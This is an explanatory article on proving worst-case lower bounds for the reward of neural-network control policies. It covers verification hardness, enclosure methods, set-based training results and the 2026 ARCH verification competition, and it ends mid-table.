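# Guaranteed lower bounds on the reward of neural network control policies

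## What it means to guarantee a policy's reward

A neural network can control a robot, a vehicle or a simulated animal by turning sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers usually train such a network by reinforcement learning. A simulator gives each command a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network to increase the total reward. Engineers then evaluate the trained network by averaging its total reward over some number of simulated episodes. This average describes only the episodes they ran, whereas a guaranteed lower bound comes with a proof that the total reward cannot fall below it in any case the proof covers, including cases nobody has simulated.

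### The control loop

At step $t$ the system has a state $s_t$, typically a list of positions and velocities. The policy $\pi$, usually a neural network here, maps what the controller observes to an action $a_t = \pi(s_t)$. The laws of motion $f$ then give the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a widely used verification program, combines the two functions into one map, $g(s) = f(s, \pi(s))$. An episode is then $g$ applied repeatedly.

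The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, and the horizon is the number of steps in it. Some authors discount the return, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A scenario is one fully specified simulation setting, consisting of a start state, the physical parameters (masses, friction) and the disturbances that may act during the episode.

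The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page documents a typical benchmark, a flat two-dimensional runner. The policy receives 17 numbers and returns six joint torques, each between -1 and 1. The reward at each step is the forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds. Over an episode, the speed terms add up to twenty times the distance covered, and the torque penalty is at most 0.6 a step, or 600 in total. The simulator slightly randomizes the start of each episode, drawing each position coordinate uniformly between -0.1 and 0.1 and each velocity from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1.

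That system is too large to work through by hand, so this example uses a much smaller one. Its state $s$ is a single number, the distance from a target at zero, and it starts somewhere in [0.9, 1.1]. The action is $-0.5s$, the next state is $s$ plus the action, the reward is $-|s|$, and the return is the sum of three rewards. From a start of 1, the states are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the return is -1.75. From 1.1, they are 1.1, 0.55 and 0.275, and the return is -1.925. The return from a starting state $s_0$ is $-1.75\,s_0$, so the true worst case, the lowest return that can occur, is -1.925. If starts are uniform over the interval, the average return is -1.75.

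### What benchmarks report

Current papers average over surprisingly few episodes. *Drift, Then Spread* (2026) introduces a training method and tests it on five simulated-robot tasks, including the cheetah. Each evaluation is the mean undiscounted return over ten episodes, and the learning curves average five training runs. Training used a discount of 0.99, so the training objective differs slightly from the score. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates each of ten training runs on ten episodes, with exploration noise switched off, and reports the mean with a 95% confidence interval. Some evaluations use more episodes. For example, *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) uses 100 per run for certain diagnostics.

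A headline reward figure is commonly based on 50 or 100 episodes, with start states drawn from the benchmark's default distribution and no adversary. Those episodes are split among five or ten separately trained networks, which leaves about ten for each policy. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean reward across training runs and does not give a lower bound on the reward of a single episode.

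A policy can perform acceptably on average and still do badly in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example, though for costs rather than rewards. It describes a policy whose mean cost per episode stays within budget, but whose worst 10% of episodes average between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget across three navigation tasks.

A more demanding kind of test adds an opponent. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three families of attack that tamper with the policy's inputs, runs each over 1,000 episodes, and reports the lowest of the three scores. That score is much more informative than an undisturbed average, but it isn't a guarantee, since a stronger attack may lower the reward further. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) makes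 the same distinction between verification, which has to hold for every possible execution, and falsification, which searches for a counterexample and proves nothing if it doesn't find one.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The policy earns at least $b$" can mean four things. The table gives each one for the small system. Where a claim needs a distribution, the start is drawn uniformly from [0.9, 1.1].

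| Claim | Best possible value of $b$ |
|---|---|
| The return is at least $b$ in one scenario (start exactly 1) | -1.75 |
| The return is at least $b$ in every scenario in a set (any start in [0.9, 1.1]) | -1.925 |
| The expected return is at least $b$ | -1.75 |
| The return is at least $b$ in all but 5% of random scenarios | -1.9075 |

The single-scenario claim is nearly trivial to establish for a deterministic simulator, since running the episode once gives the return. It is harder to establish when the scenario permits disturbances, such as a small sensor error at every step, because one scenario then contains infinitely many possible episodes.

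A lower bound on the expected return can be true even if the return of a particular episode falls below it. In the small system, half of all starts give a return below -1.75. The expected return also depends on the distribution of starts, so a bound for one distribution may not hold for another.

The fourth claim usually comes with two percentages. One is the risk, the share of new scenarios on which the guarantee may fail. The other is the confidence, the probability that this share is no larger than stated. The table needs no confidence level because the distribution is known exactly. In practice, the proof rests on a random sample of scenarios, which may not represent the distribution well.

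A bound for every scenario in a set is the strongest of the four. It implies the same bound on the expected return for any distribution over that set, and the same bound for all but 5% of scenarios. Neither of these weaker bounds implies the bound for every scenario. Proving a bound at a thousand start points in [0.9, 1.1] does not prove it for the points between them. Covering the whole interval requires proofs that each hold over a small region, with no gaps between regions. Alternatively, a statistical argument can turn the thousand proofs into a claim of the fourth kind.

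The strongest claim, a bound for every start the benchmark can produce, is not always available as stated. The cheetah's starting velocities are normally distributed and have no upper limit, so the set of possible starts is unbounded. Anyone who wants a bound for every start must first cut off the distribution, and the guarantee then does not cover starts beyond the cutoff.

### Why checking single decisions is not enough

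Most verification tools for neural networks check whether the output of a single pass through the network stays within given limits for every input in a given box. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini call this step-wise verification and judge it the most mature branch of the field. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the property to verify is that the policy does not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a small distance of the true one.

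A step-wise check does not account for how the action affects the world. In the small system, a tool could prove that every observation in [0.9, 1.1] leads to an action in [-0.55, -0.45]. If the physics changed so that the next state was $2.5s$ plus the action, the same policy would still pass this check. But the state would double at every step instead of halving, the return would be $-7s_0$, and the worst case would drop from -1.925 to -7.7.

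Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose a sensor error of at most 0.1 at each step shifts the action by at most 0.05. In the doubling system, each shift doubles at every later step, so after ten steps the state can be off by about 51. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be locally robust at every step, as this one is, and still fail over a long horizon.

Bounding the return therefore requires analyzing the whole loop. Each step requires the reachable set, which is all the states the controlled system can be in at that point, or a set that contains it. Tools for this are less established, and the same survey found no standardized benchmark for multi-step verification.

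### Soundness, and why exact answers are expensive

A verification method is sound if it never certifies anything false. For a policy's return, this means the verified lower bound never exceeds the true worst case. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, calls a method complete only if it also always returns either an input that violates the property or a proof that none exists. A sound but incomplete method may answer "unknown" or give a bound that is lower than necessary, but anything it certifies is still true. An unsound bound is not a guarantee, even if it is close to the true worst case, because it may be too high.

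Soundness is relative to the model, of course. A proof about $f$ covers a real robot only as far as $f$ describes the robot.

Completeness makes verification computationally hard. Most of these networks consist of ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$, so each unit is either on and passes its input through unchanged, or off and outputs zero. If we fix which units are on, the whole network is linear, and a linear program finds its lowest output quickly. But $k$ undecided units allow up to $2^k$ on/off patterns. Guy Katz and colleagues presented an early solver for this problem in *Reluplex* (2017), tested it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance network, and argued that the problem is NP-complete. That would mean that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, assuming P ≠ NP. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*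 (2022). They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

One of the simplest constructions fits in a paragraph. Soltanalian takes a graph and gives every node $i$ an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1. For every edge the network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - x_i) = |x_i - x_j|,$$

and the output adds these up. With all other inputs held still, the total is convex in $x_i$, so moving $x_i$ to whichever of 0 and 1 gives the larger total never lowers it. Some maximum therefore has only zeros and ones as inputs, and there the total simply counts the edges whose two ends differ. Finding the maximum means finding the largest cut of the graph, a classic NP-hard problem. Put a minus sign in front and call the result a reward, and the exact worst case is already NP-hard for an episode of one step.

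Later work has closed several of the hoped-for escape routes:

- **Settling for an approximation.** Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum to within any fixed factor is NP-hard too. They also showed that, under a standard assumption, simply enumerating the linear pieces is essentially the best exact method. The cost of that is exponential in the number of inputs.
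- **Keeping the network thin.** Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide with one real input, provided they may be deep. This one seems particularly relevant to control, because an episode written out step by step is just such a deep, narrow computation. A small state is no protection if the horizon is long.
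- **Hoping that hard cases are freak coincidences of the weights.** Soltanalian added random noise to every weight and showed that the hardness survives.

These statements all concern the worst instance someone could build. None implies that a typical trained policy is hard to verify, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no such claim.

### Three ways to enclose what a network can do

Practical tools mostly compute an enclosure instead, which is a set guaranteed to contain every reachable value and which usually contains some unreachable ones. A bound that holds over the enclosure also holds over the reachable set, so it is sound, but the unreachable values can make it looser than necessary. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes the choice between methods as a tradeoff between computation time and conservatism. Most of this tradeoff concerns how much information a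 method keeps about which values can occur together.

**Intervals** keep the least information. The tool computes a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron, layer by layer, which is very fast. In the construction above for a triangle (three nodes with an edge between each pair), every difference $x_i - x_j$ lies in [-1, 1], so every ReLU lies in [0, 1]. With six ReLUs, the interval method proves that the total is at most 6. The true maximum is 2, because any split of three nodes into two groups leaves at least one edge inside a group. The interval bound is looser because intervals cannot record that $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ are never both positive.

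**Zonotopes** keep linear links. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments:

$$c + e_1 g_1 + \dots + e_k g_k, \qquad \text{each } e_i \in [-1, 1].$$

Different quantities can share the same symbol $e_i$, so subtracting one from another can cancel it. Addition and multiplication by constants are exact. A ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative is not linear, so the tool covers its graph with a slanted strip and adds a new symbol for the output's vertical position within the strip. For an input $z$ in [-1, 1], the strip runs from $z/2$ to $z/2 + 1/2$.

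**Linear bound propagation**, the method inside alpha-beta-CROWN, gives each undecided ReLU two straight lines, one below and one above. For an input between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$, Li and colleagues use

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - \ell)}{u - \ell}, \qquad \alpha \in [0, 1].$$

The tool then works backwards from the output. To get a lower bound, it replaces each unit with its lower line if the unit's coefficient is positive and its upper line if it is negative, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function that lies below the true output everywhere in the input box. Its minimum over the box, which is at a corner, is the lower bound. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. If the bound is too loose, splitting the box into smaller cells tightens it.

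For the triangle, the two upper lines belonging to an edge are $(z+1)/2$ and $(-z+1)/2$. They sum to 1 for every $z$, so the proved maximum falls from 6 to 3. The zonotope strips also give 3. Both methods account for the tradeoff between an edge's two units, but not for the constraints among the three edges.

### The small system, worked through

For the start in [0.9, 1.1], an interval analysis computes a range for the action and a range for the state, then adds them as if they were unrelated.

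| Step | States that can occur | Interval for the state | Interval for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.9, 1.1] | [-0.55, -0.45] |
| 1 | [0.45, 0.55] | [0.35, 0.65] | [-0.325, -0.175] |
| 2 | [0.225, 0.275] | [0.025, 0.475] | not needed |

The upper end, 0.65, comes from adding the action -0.45 to the state 1.1. But the policy takes that action at 0.9. At 1.1 its action is -0.55, so the next state is 0.55. Step 2 again combines states with actions the policy doesn't take in them, and it starts from a range that is already too wide. The lowest rewards over the three intervals are -1.1, -0.65 and -0.475, so the verified bound is their sum, -2.225.

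A zonotope writes the start as $1 + 0.1e$ with $e$ in [-1, 1]. The action is then $-0.5 - 0.05e$, with the same $e$, and the next state is

$$(1 + 0.1e) + (-0.5 - 0.05e) = 0.5 + 0.05e.$$

The state after that is $0.25 + 0.025e$. All three states are positive for every $e$, so $|s| = s$ and the return is $-1.75 - 0.175e$. The exact worst-case return is $-1.925$, at $e = 1$.

Linear bound propagation reaches the same bound by working backward from the last reward. That reward is $-s_2$, and $s_2 = 0.5s_1$, so the last two rewards sum to $-1.5s_1$. Substituting $s_1 = 0.5s_0$ gives $-1.75s_0$ for all three, and the minimum over [0.9, 1.1] is -1.925, at $s_0 = 1.1$. The bound is exact only because the system is linear over every state it can reach. A real network with undecided ReLUs would make it somewhat loose, as the triangle relaxation did.

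The average was -1.75 and the interval bound -2.225, a gap of 0.475. It has two parts with quite different meanings:

- **0.175 is real.** It separates the average from the true worst case. A start of 1.1 really does earn that much less than the average, and no cleverer proof will change it. Only a better policy or a narrower set of starts can.
- **0.30 comes from loose analysis.** It separates the true worst case from the verified bound. No episode ever loses it, and switching from intervals to zonotopes removes all of it.

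The loose part tends to grow rapidly over successive steps. In this system the true range of states halves at each step, while the interval grows by half, from a width of 0.2 to 0.3, then 0.45, and so on. Over ten steps the average is about -2.00 and the true worst case about -2.20, so the real part has barely changed, to 0.20, but the interval bound is about -13.3. Everett identifies the feedback loop as the cause, since the slack in one step's output becomes part of the next step's input.

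Adding up the worst reward of each step gives a valid lower bound, but it can also introduce slack, because different steps may have their worst rewards in different episodes. This doesn't happen in the small system, where 1.1 is the worst start for all three rewards. Suppose instead that the first reward were $s_0$ and the second $-2s_1$. Since $s_1 = 0.5s_0$, the two rewards always add up to 0, but their separate minima are 0.9 and -1.1, which add up to -0.2. To avoid this slack, a tool has to bound the whole sum as one function of the start. Alpha-beta-CROWN can do this because Li and colleagues treat a summed cost over many steps as a single computation.

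For a real policy the true worst case is unknown, so we can't measure the two parts directly. An attack helps because the true worst case must lie between its result and the verified bound. Even a crude attack is useful, such as drawing ten random starts and keeping the worst. In the small system, that start is about 1.08 on average, with a return of about -1.89. The 0.14 between the average return and this attack result is then certainly a real drop. The remaining 0.33, down to the interval bound of -2.225, could be a real drop or looseness in the bound, and finding out requires a stronger attack or a tighter proof.

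## A worst-case reward bound computed from known equations of motion

When a system's equations of motion are available, a program can enclose every state the system might visit and find the worst reward in each enclosure. Wendl, Koller and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich use this approach in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They train policies so that the enclosures stay small, then compute a lower bound on each policy's return. The final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, adds a comparison of verification tools and an experiment on a simulated hopping robot.

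### From enclosures to a number

The disturbance in this work is an error in the policy's observations. At every step, an adversary may shift each observed quantity by up to $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius. The shift doesn't change the vehicle's actual state, but the policy reacts to a slightly wrong one.

The enclosures come from CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the same group. CORA's *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* page lists ONNX, a common exchange format, among the network formats it can import, so the policy can come from other software. The calculation then runs as follows:

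1. CORA puts a box of half-width $\epsilon$ around the current state, to represent everything the policy might observe.
2. It passes this box through the network as a zonotope, which gives an enclosure of the possible actions.
3. It applies the equations of motion to all of those actions at once and encloses every state up to the next decision, including the states in between.
4. It repeats this up to the horizon, carrying all the accumulated uncertainty along.
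5. The worst reward over each step's enclosure, discounted, goes into a sum.

The formula that Wendl and colleagues give for the last step applies to rewards that are weighted distances to a goal $s^*$, that is, $r = -w^\top |s - s^*|$ with non-negative weights $w$. If $\mathcal{S}_t$ is the enclosure at step $t$, the verified bound from a start $s_0$ is

$$\underline{V}(s_0) = -\sum_{t=0}^{t_{\text{end}}} \gamma^t \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}_t} w^\top |s - s^*|.$$

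In each coordinate, the maximum distance from the goal is at most the centre's distance from the goal plus half the enclosure's width. Suppose a drone should hover at height 0 with speed 0, and the reward weights height by 1 and speed by 0.01. If the enclosure is centred at height 0.5 and speed -1, with half-widths of 0.2 and 0.5, the weighted distance is at most $(0.5 + 0.2) + 0.01 \times (1 + 0.5) = 0.715$. That step contributes -0.715 to the bound before discounting.

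The paper also prints a shortcut that can underestimate the maximum. It adds the weighted coordinates before measuring the width of the sum, so movements in opposite directions can cancel. For example, suppose a vehicle's goal is at the origin and its enclosure is $x = 0.2e$ and $y = -0.2e$, for the same $e$ in [-1, 1]. With weights of 1, the distance $|x| + |y|$ reaches 0.4, but the shortcut gives 0 because $x + y$ is always 0. A reward bound from the shortcut could therefore be too high, which would make it unsound. Adding the half-widths coordinate by coordinate, as in the drone example, avoids this. The error can hardly matter in two of the paper's four tasks, where the second coordinate is a velocity with a weight of only 0.01. It could matter in the other two, which weight two position coordinates equally.

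### Why the sum can be lower than any real episode

The formula takes the worst reward at each step separately. These rewards can come from different episodes, so the bound can be too low even if every enclosure is exact.

For example, suppose a puck on ice is one unit from its target. The policy pushes it once, and because of the observation error, the resulting speed can be anything from 0.4 to 0.8 units per step. The puck then coasts for two steps, and the reward at each step is minus the distance to the target.

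| Speed | Distance at step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (stops short of the target) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | -1.8 |
| 0.8 (overshoots it) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | -1.8 |
| Largest distance at each step | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | -2.2 |

No speed in the range gives a reward below -1.8, because the total distance is a convex function of the speed and so is largest at one end of the range. The formula gives -2.2 because it combines the slow puck's distance at step 1 with the fast puck's distance at step 2, although no puck travels at both speeds. The difference of 0.4 comes from this combination, not from the network or the quality of the enclosures.

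Many policies sometimes arrive late and sometimes overshoot, so this kind of slack probably occurs in the real tasks too. Wendl and colleagues don't measure how much of it their bounds contain.

### What the bound covers

The bound holds for one start point and every sequence of observation errors up to $\epsilon$. Of the four claims in the previous section, it is the single-scenario guarantee, though the observation errors make it non-trivial. In one task, the start height can be anywhere between -4 and 4, but the formula covers only one start at a time. CORA could begin from a set of starts, and the same sum would then hold for the whole set, but the enclosures would be wider and the bound lower.

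The bound also covers only the time up to the horizon, which is 3 seconds in three of the tasks and 8 seconds in the fourth. An episode of the cheetah benchmark lasts 50 seconds, which gives the bound much more time to loosen.

In one of the tasks, a vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and it loses an extra point for every step inside the obstacle. The printed sum has no term for this penalty. The bound is still complete if the enclosures never touch the obstacle, because the penalty is then zero. Otherwise, a sound bound has to subtract one more discounted point for each step at which they overlap.

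The proof covers only the model, not the real system. To bring the two closer, Wendl and colleagues point to reachset conformance, a method for fitting a model so that its reachable sets contain the measurements of the real system. The fitted model is consistent with the data collected so far, but it may still be incorrect.

### Training a policy whose output sets stay small

The training method starts from deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the discounted return from taking a given action in a given state. DDPG adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate.

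The usual way to make such a policy robust is to search for harmful observations near the true ones during training and train the policy on them. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, point out that networks trained this way resist attacks well but remain hard to verify, because their enclosures have large approximation errors. Some earlier methods propagated sets during training but used only the gradient of the worst output in the set. For classifiers, Koller and colleagues instead compute a different gradient for every point in the output set. Part of each gradient points toward the set's centre, so a single update shrinks the whole set.

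Wendl and colleagues bring this to control. During training, the program places a box of half-width 0.1 around the state and passes it through the actor, which gives a zonotope of possible actions. The simulator executes only the action at the centre, with some exploration noise, so collecting data works much as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. The update then moves the centre toward a higher estimated return, as in DDPG, and shrinks the zonotope around it. The shrinking comes from a penalty on the width of the set,

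$$\frac{\eta}{\epsilon} \ln(\text{width}),$$

with one such term for each action coordinate and $\eta = 0.1$ for the actor. Because of the logarithm, halving a narrow set reduces the loss as much as halving a wide one, so the incentive to shrink doesn't fade as the set gets smaller.

The actor-only variant, SA-PC (set-based actor, point-based critic), is one of two main variants and penalises the width of the action set. The actor-critic variant, SA-SC, also passes the states and actions through the critic as sets and penalises the spread of the critic's return estimates. A weight $\omega$ sets the balance between the two penalties, from only the spread of estimated returns at 0 to only the spread of actions at 1.

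The actor-only penalty applies equally to all variation in the action, even variation that barely affects the return. The critic-based penalty can tolerate such harmless variation if the critic has learned to identify it. It is also much slower, because the program has to store whole action sets and propagate them through a second network. On the one-dimensional drone task, ten training epochs took 1.58 seconds with standard DDPG, 2.77 with SA-PC and 7.92 with SA-SC.

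Both penalties make the policy's individual decisions less sensitive to wrong observations, in the hope that the enclosures of the whole loop also stay small. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) instead enclose the states over the full horizon (24 steps in one task) at every training iteration and penalise the volume of each enclosure. This requires equations of motion that the software can differentiate, whereas the Munich method needs the equations only for the proof after training. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) have since run this kind of computation on graphics processors and tested it on systems with up to 72 dimensions. They class CORA with the tools designed mainly for checking a finished controller.

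Researchers have also used set-based training to guarantee properties other than return. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses it to train and verify a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply it to robots that steer by camera. Propagating sets through a large vision network takes too much computation and gives bounds that are too loose, so they freeze that network and propagate sets only through the smaller policy that follows it. They bound how far the action can deviate, with a stated probability.

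### Experiments on four small systems

Wendl and colleagues used four tasks:

- **One-dimensional quadrotor.** A drone with two state variables, height and vertical speed, has to hover at height 0.
- **Inverted pendulum.** The policy has to balance a pendulum upright, again with two state variables.
- **Navigation.** A vehicle with four state variables drives from (3, 3) to the origin. The obstacle is a square between 1 and 2 in both directions, directly on the straight path.
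- **Two-dimensional quadrotor.** A drone with six state variables has to stabilise its position and height.

Every policy has two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 ReLU units. The comparison includes standard DDPG and several methods that train on attacks. These attacks include Naive and Grad, which use the critic to find harmful observations, and MAD (maximum action difference), which searches for the observation that changes the action most.

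The results, including the plotted "verified performance", are averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals. Each trained network has its own proved bound, but the average of these bounds isn't a guarantee for any one network, since some individual bounds may be lower. Someone deploying one of these policies would need that policy's own bound.

The set-trained policies remained verifiable at perturbation radii up to 9 times larger than the other policies did. As the radius grew, they also had higher verified bounds on all the tasks. On the one-dimensional quadrotor, even at a radius of 0.15, larger than the 0.1 used in training, the enclosure of the SA-PC policy was small enough to prove that the drone stays stable.

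That quadrotor is a particularly favourable case because its physics is linear. Its vertical acceleration is $10(a + 1) - 9.81$, where $a$ is the action, so enclosing the physics adds no looseness to the bound. Any looseness comes from the network, the feedback loop and the step-by-step sum.

Set-trained policies were also quicker to verify. For the navigation task, Wendl and colleagues gave a standard policy and a set-trained one to four verification tools:

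| Tool | Standard policy | Set-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423.45 s | 1.99 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130.12 s | 20.65 s |
| JuliaReach | could not verify | 4.49 s |
| NNV | could not verify | 1,903.24 s |

All four tools verified the set-trained policy, but only two verified the standard one. This is good evidence that the benefit doesn't just come from training and checking with the same zonotope software. The speed-up depends heavily on the tool: it is about 213-fold in CORA but only about 6-fold in CROWN-Reach. NNV took more than half an hour even for the set-trained policy, which is easier to verify.

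CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the standard policy met the specification in this test. The differences in the table therefore reflect how hard the proof was, and don't show that the standard policy drove any worse.

### Is a low bound a sign of a fragile policy?

Policies trained on the Naive attack did better than standard policies under that attack, and policies trained on the Grad attack did better than standard policies under Grad. However, the verified bounds for Naive-, Grad- and MAD-trained policies were no better than those for standard policies on any of the tasks. Wendl and colleagues conclude that training on attacks only helps against the attack used in training.

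The bounds do not fully support that conclusion, because a low bound can come from a real vulnerability or from loose enclosures. The true worst case of the attack-trained policies could have improved considerably without changing the bound.

There is some evidence for each explanation. In the 2024 preprint, Wendl and colleagues suggested that the Naive and Grad attacks may be weak, since both depend on the quality of the critic. A policy trained on weak attacks would remain vulnerable to stronger ones. The paper's opening illustration also shows simulated runs of a standard navigation policy driving into the obstacle, so that policy is unsafe however good the analysis is.

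The clearest evidence on loose enclosures comes from Chaudhury and colleagues, who trained two policies for a wheeled vehicle with a loss that penalised the volume of the enclosures, using a weight of 4 for one policy and 0.05 for the other. In simulation the two policies behaved almost identically, and their sampled reachable states were nearly the same, but the computed enclosures were much tighter for the policy with the heavier penalty. So a penalty on enclosure size can raise a verified bound while hardly changing what the policy does. This probably explains part of the Munich improvement, but how much is unclear, because the Munich penalty acts on both the policy's real sensitivity and the looseness of the analysis.

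The verified bounds can be checked against returns under attack, but on the one-dimensional quadrotor the two are far apart. Wendl and colleagues report these results only as curves, but the axes in the preprint show the rough scale. For radii up to about 0.5, the axis runs from -150 to 0 for verified bounds, from -35 to -20 for returns under the Naive attack, and from -15 to 5 for returns under the Grad attack. At large radii, the gap between the bound and the attacked return can apparently exceed 100, several times the size of the attacked return, which leaves the true worst case largely undetermined.

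The choice of attack also makes an enormous difference. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports results for a standard policy on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with a perturbation radius of 0.15. Each figure is an average over twenty episodes:

| Disturbance | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 6,583 |
| Uniform random noise | 996 |
| MAD attack | -27 |
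| Strongest learned attacker | -1,953 |

A learned attacker is a policy trained by reinforcement learning to lower the victim's return. Relying on the MAD attack alone would have overestimated the worst-case return by almost 2,000 points. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* therefore trains its attackers separately for every policy it evaluates, which takes considerable computation.

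### The price in ordinary performance

A policy that ignores its observations has the narrowest possible output set because observation errors cannot change its actions, but it is useless. Penalizing width therefore conflicts with performing the task, as the small system from the previous section illustrates numerically.

Let the system start at exactly 1, and let the policy respond to an observation $o$ with the action $-ko$. The original policy has $k = 0.5$. A more cautious one has $k = 0.2$, which makes its range of actions 60% narrower. With observation errors of up to $\epsilon$ at each step, the worst-case returns are

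$$-1.75 - 1.25\,\epsilon \quad (k = 0.5), \qquad\qquad -2.44 - 0.56\,\epsilon \quad (k = 0.2).$$

Without errors, the cautious policy does clearly worse because it approaches the target more slowly. But its guaranteed reward falls less as $\epsilon$ increases, and the two lines cross at $\epsilon = 1$, beyond which the cautious policy has the better guarantee. Which policy is preferable therefore depends on how large the errors really are.

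Wendl and colleagues found the same pattern. SA-PC had the best verified bounds at large radii, but at small radii it could do worse than standard training. In the one-dimensional quadrotor task, the SA-PC quadrotor flew more slowly and reached the target height later. SA-SC with $\omega = 0$ stayed close to standard training at small radii, but its bound then fell faster as the radius grew. An even mix, $\omega = 0.5$, behaved much like SA-PC at large radii and lost less performance at small ones. Increasing the penalty strength $\eta$ lowered the bound slightly at zero error and raised it at large errors, but very large values slowed training or kept it from converging.

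### No proof for the hopping robot

The last experiment used Hopper, a one-legged robot in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that the cheetah benchmark also uses. Wendl and colleagues trained a policy for Hopper with their unmodified method but could not compute a bound for it, because existing verification tools don't support MuJoCo's dynamics. They call a provable lower bound on the worst-case return "currently out of reach" for such systems, and attribute this to the verification step rather than to their training method.

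They fell back on attacks, running 50 episodes under MAD and 200 with uniform random noise and recording the worst returns. The SA-PC policy did consistently better than the alternatives under both. This is encouraging, but they argue against relying on this kind of evidence in the rest of their paper. On Ant, MAD and random noise were far weaker than a learned attacker, so a learned attacker might change the size of SA-PC's advantage on Hopper, or even the ranking.

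Training was also much slower than on the small tasks. Ten epochs of SA-PC took 343.56 seconds on Hopper, compared with 44.70 for standard DDPG. The paper calls this a moderate increase, but it is nearly eightfold, while the increase on the small tasks was less than twofold.

Legged robots are hard to analyze with reachability methods because their motion is hybrid. It is smooth while the foot is in the air or on the ground, but changes abruptly at each impact. If an enclosure includes some states with the foot on the ground and others with it in the air, the analysis has to follow both cases. *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (2026) makes progress on this with a set-based method that estimates the region of attraction of a hybrid system, the set of states from which it settles into its regular motion. Such a result can show that a robot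 recovers its gait after a disturbance, but it doesn't bound the reward. To get a bound on the return in MuJoCo, other researchers have replaced the simulator with a learned model that a verification tool can handle.

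## How far current tools can carry a proof: the 2026 verification competition

The tasks that the Munich group could verify had at most six state variables and lasted at most 8 seconds. The yearly competition of ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, shows more broadly what verification tools can handle. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth round for systems with neural network controllers.

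### Rules, tools and results

Each benchmark consists of equations of motion, one or more trained networks, a set of start states and a property to prove. The properties are mostly about safety (never entering a given region) or reaching a goal in time, and none is about a return. A tool can output "verified", "falsified" (with a run that breaks the property) or "unknown". The teams tune their tools to each benchmark, and a server runs every entry on the same 64-core machine. The organisers choose not to rank the results.

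Four tools entered in 2026, and they tackled 12 benchmarks:

- CORA, the Munich toolbox, used polynomial zonotopes, which can also represent curved sets.
- CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the physics. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains its error.
- JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the physics, but zonotopes for the network.
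- immrax uses intervals and polytopes. It assumes that the policy reacts continuously, whereas in the benchmarks the policy holds each action until its next decision.

That assumption can change the result. On a single pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools proved the property for the original system.

None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. These four benchmarks cover the range of difficulty:

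| Benchmark | State variables | Network | Decisions | Start set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 50 | Lead car's position within a 20 m range, the rest narrow | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor: climb to a height near 1 and stay there | 12 | 3 hidden layers of 64 | 50 | Positions and velocities within ±0.4, the other six variables exactly 0 | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 3,466 s, JuliaReach unknown |
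| CartPole: bring cart and pole almost to rest within 8 s | 4 | At most 1,000 neurons | 500 | Position and angle within ±0.1, their velocities within ±0.05 | Only CORA, in 227 s, after shrinking the start set |
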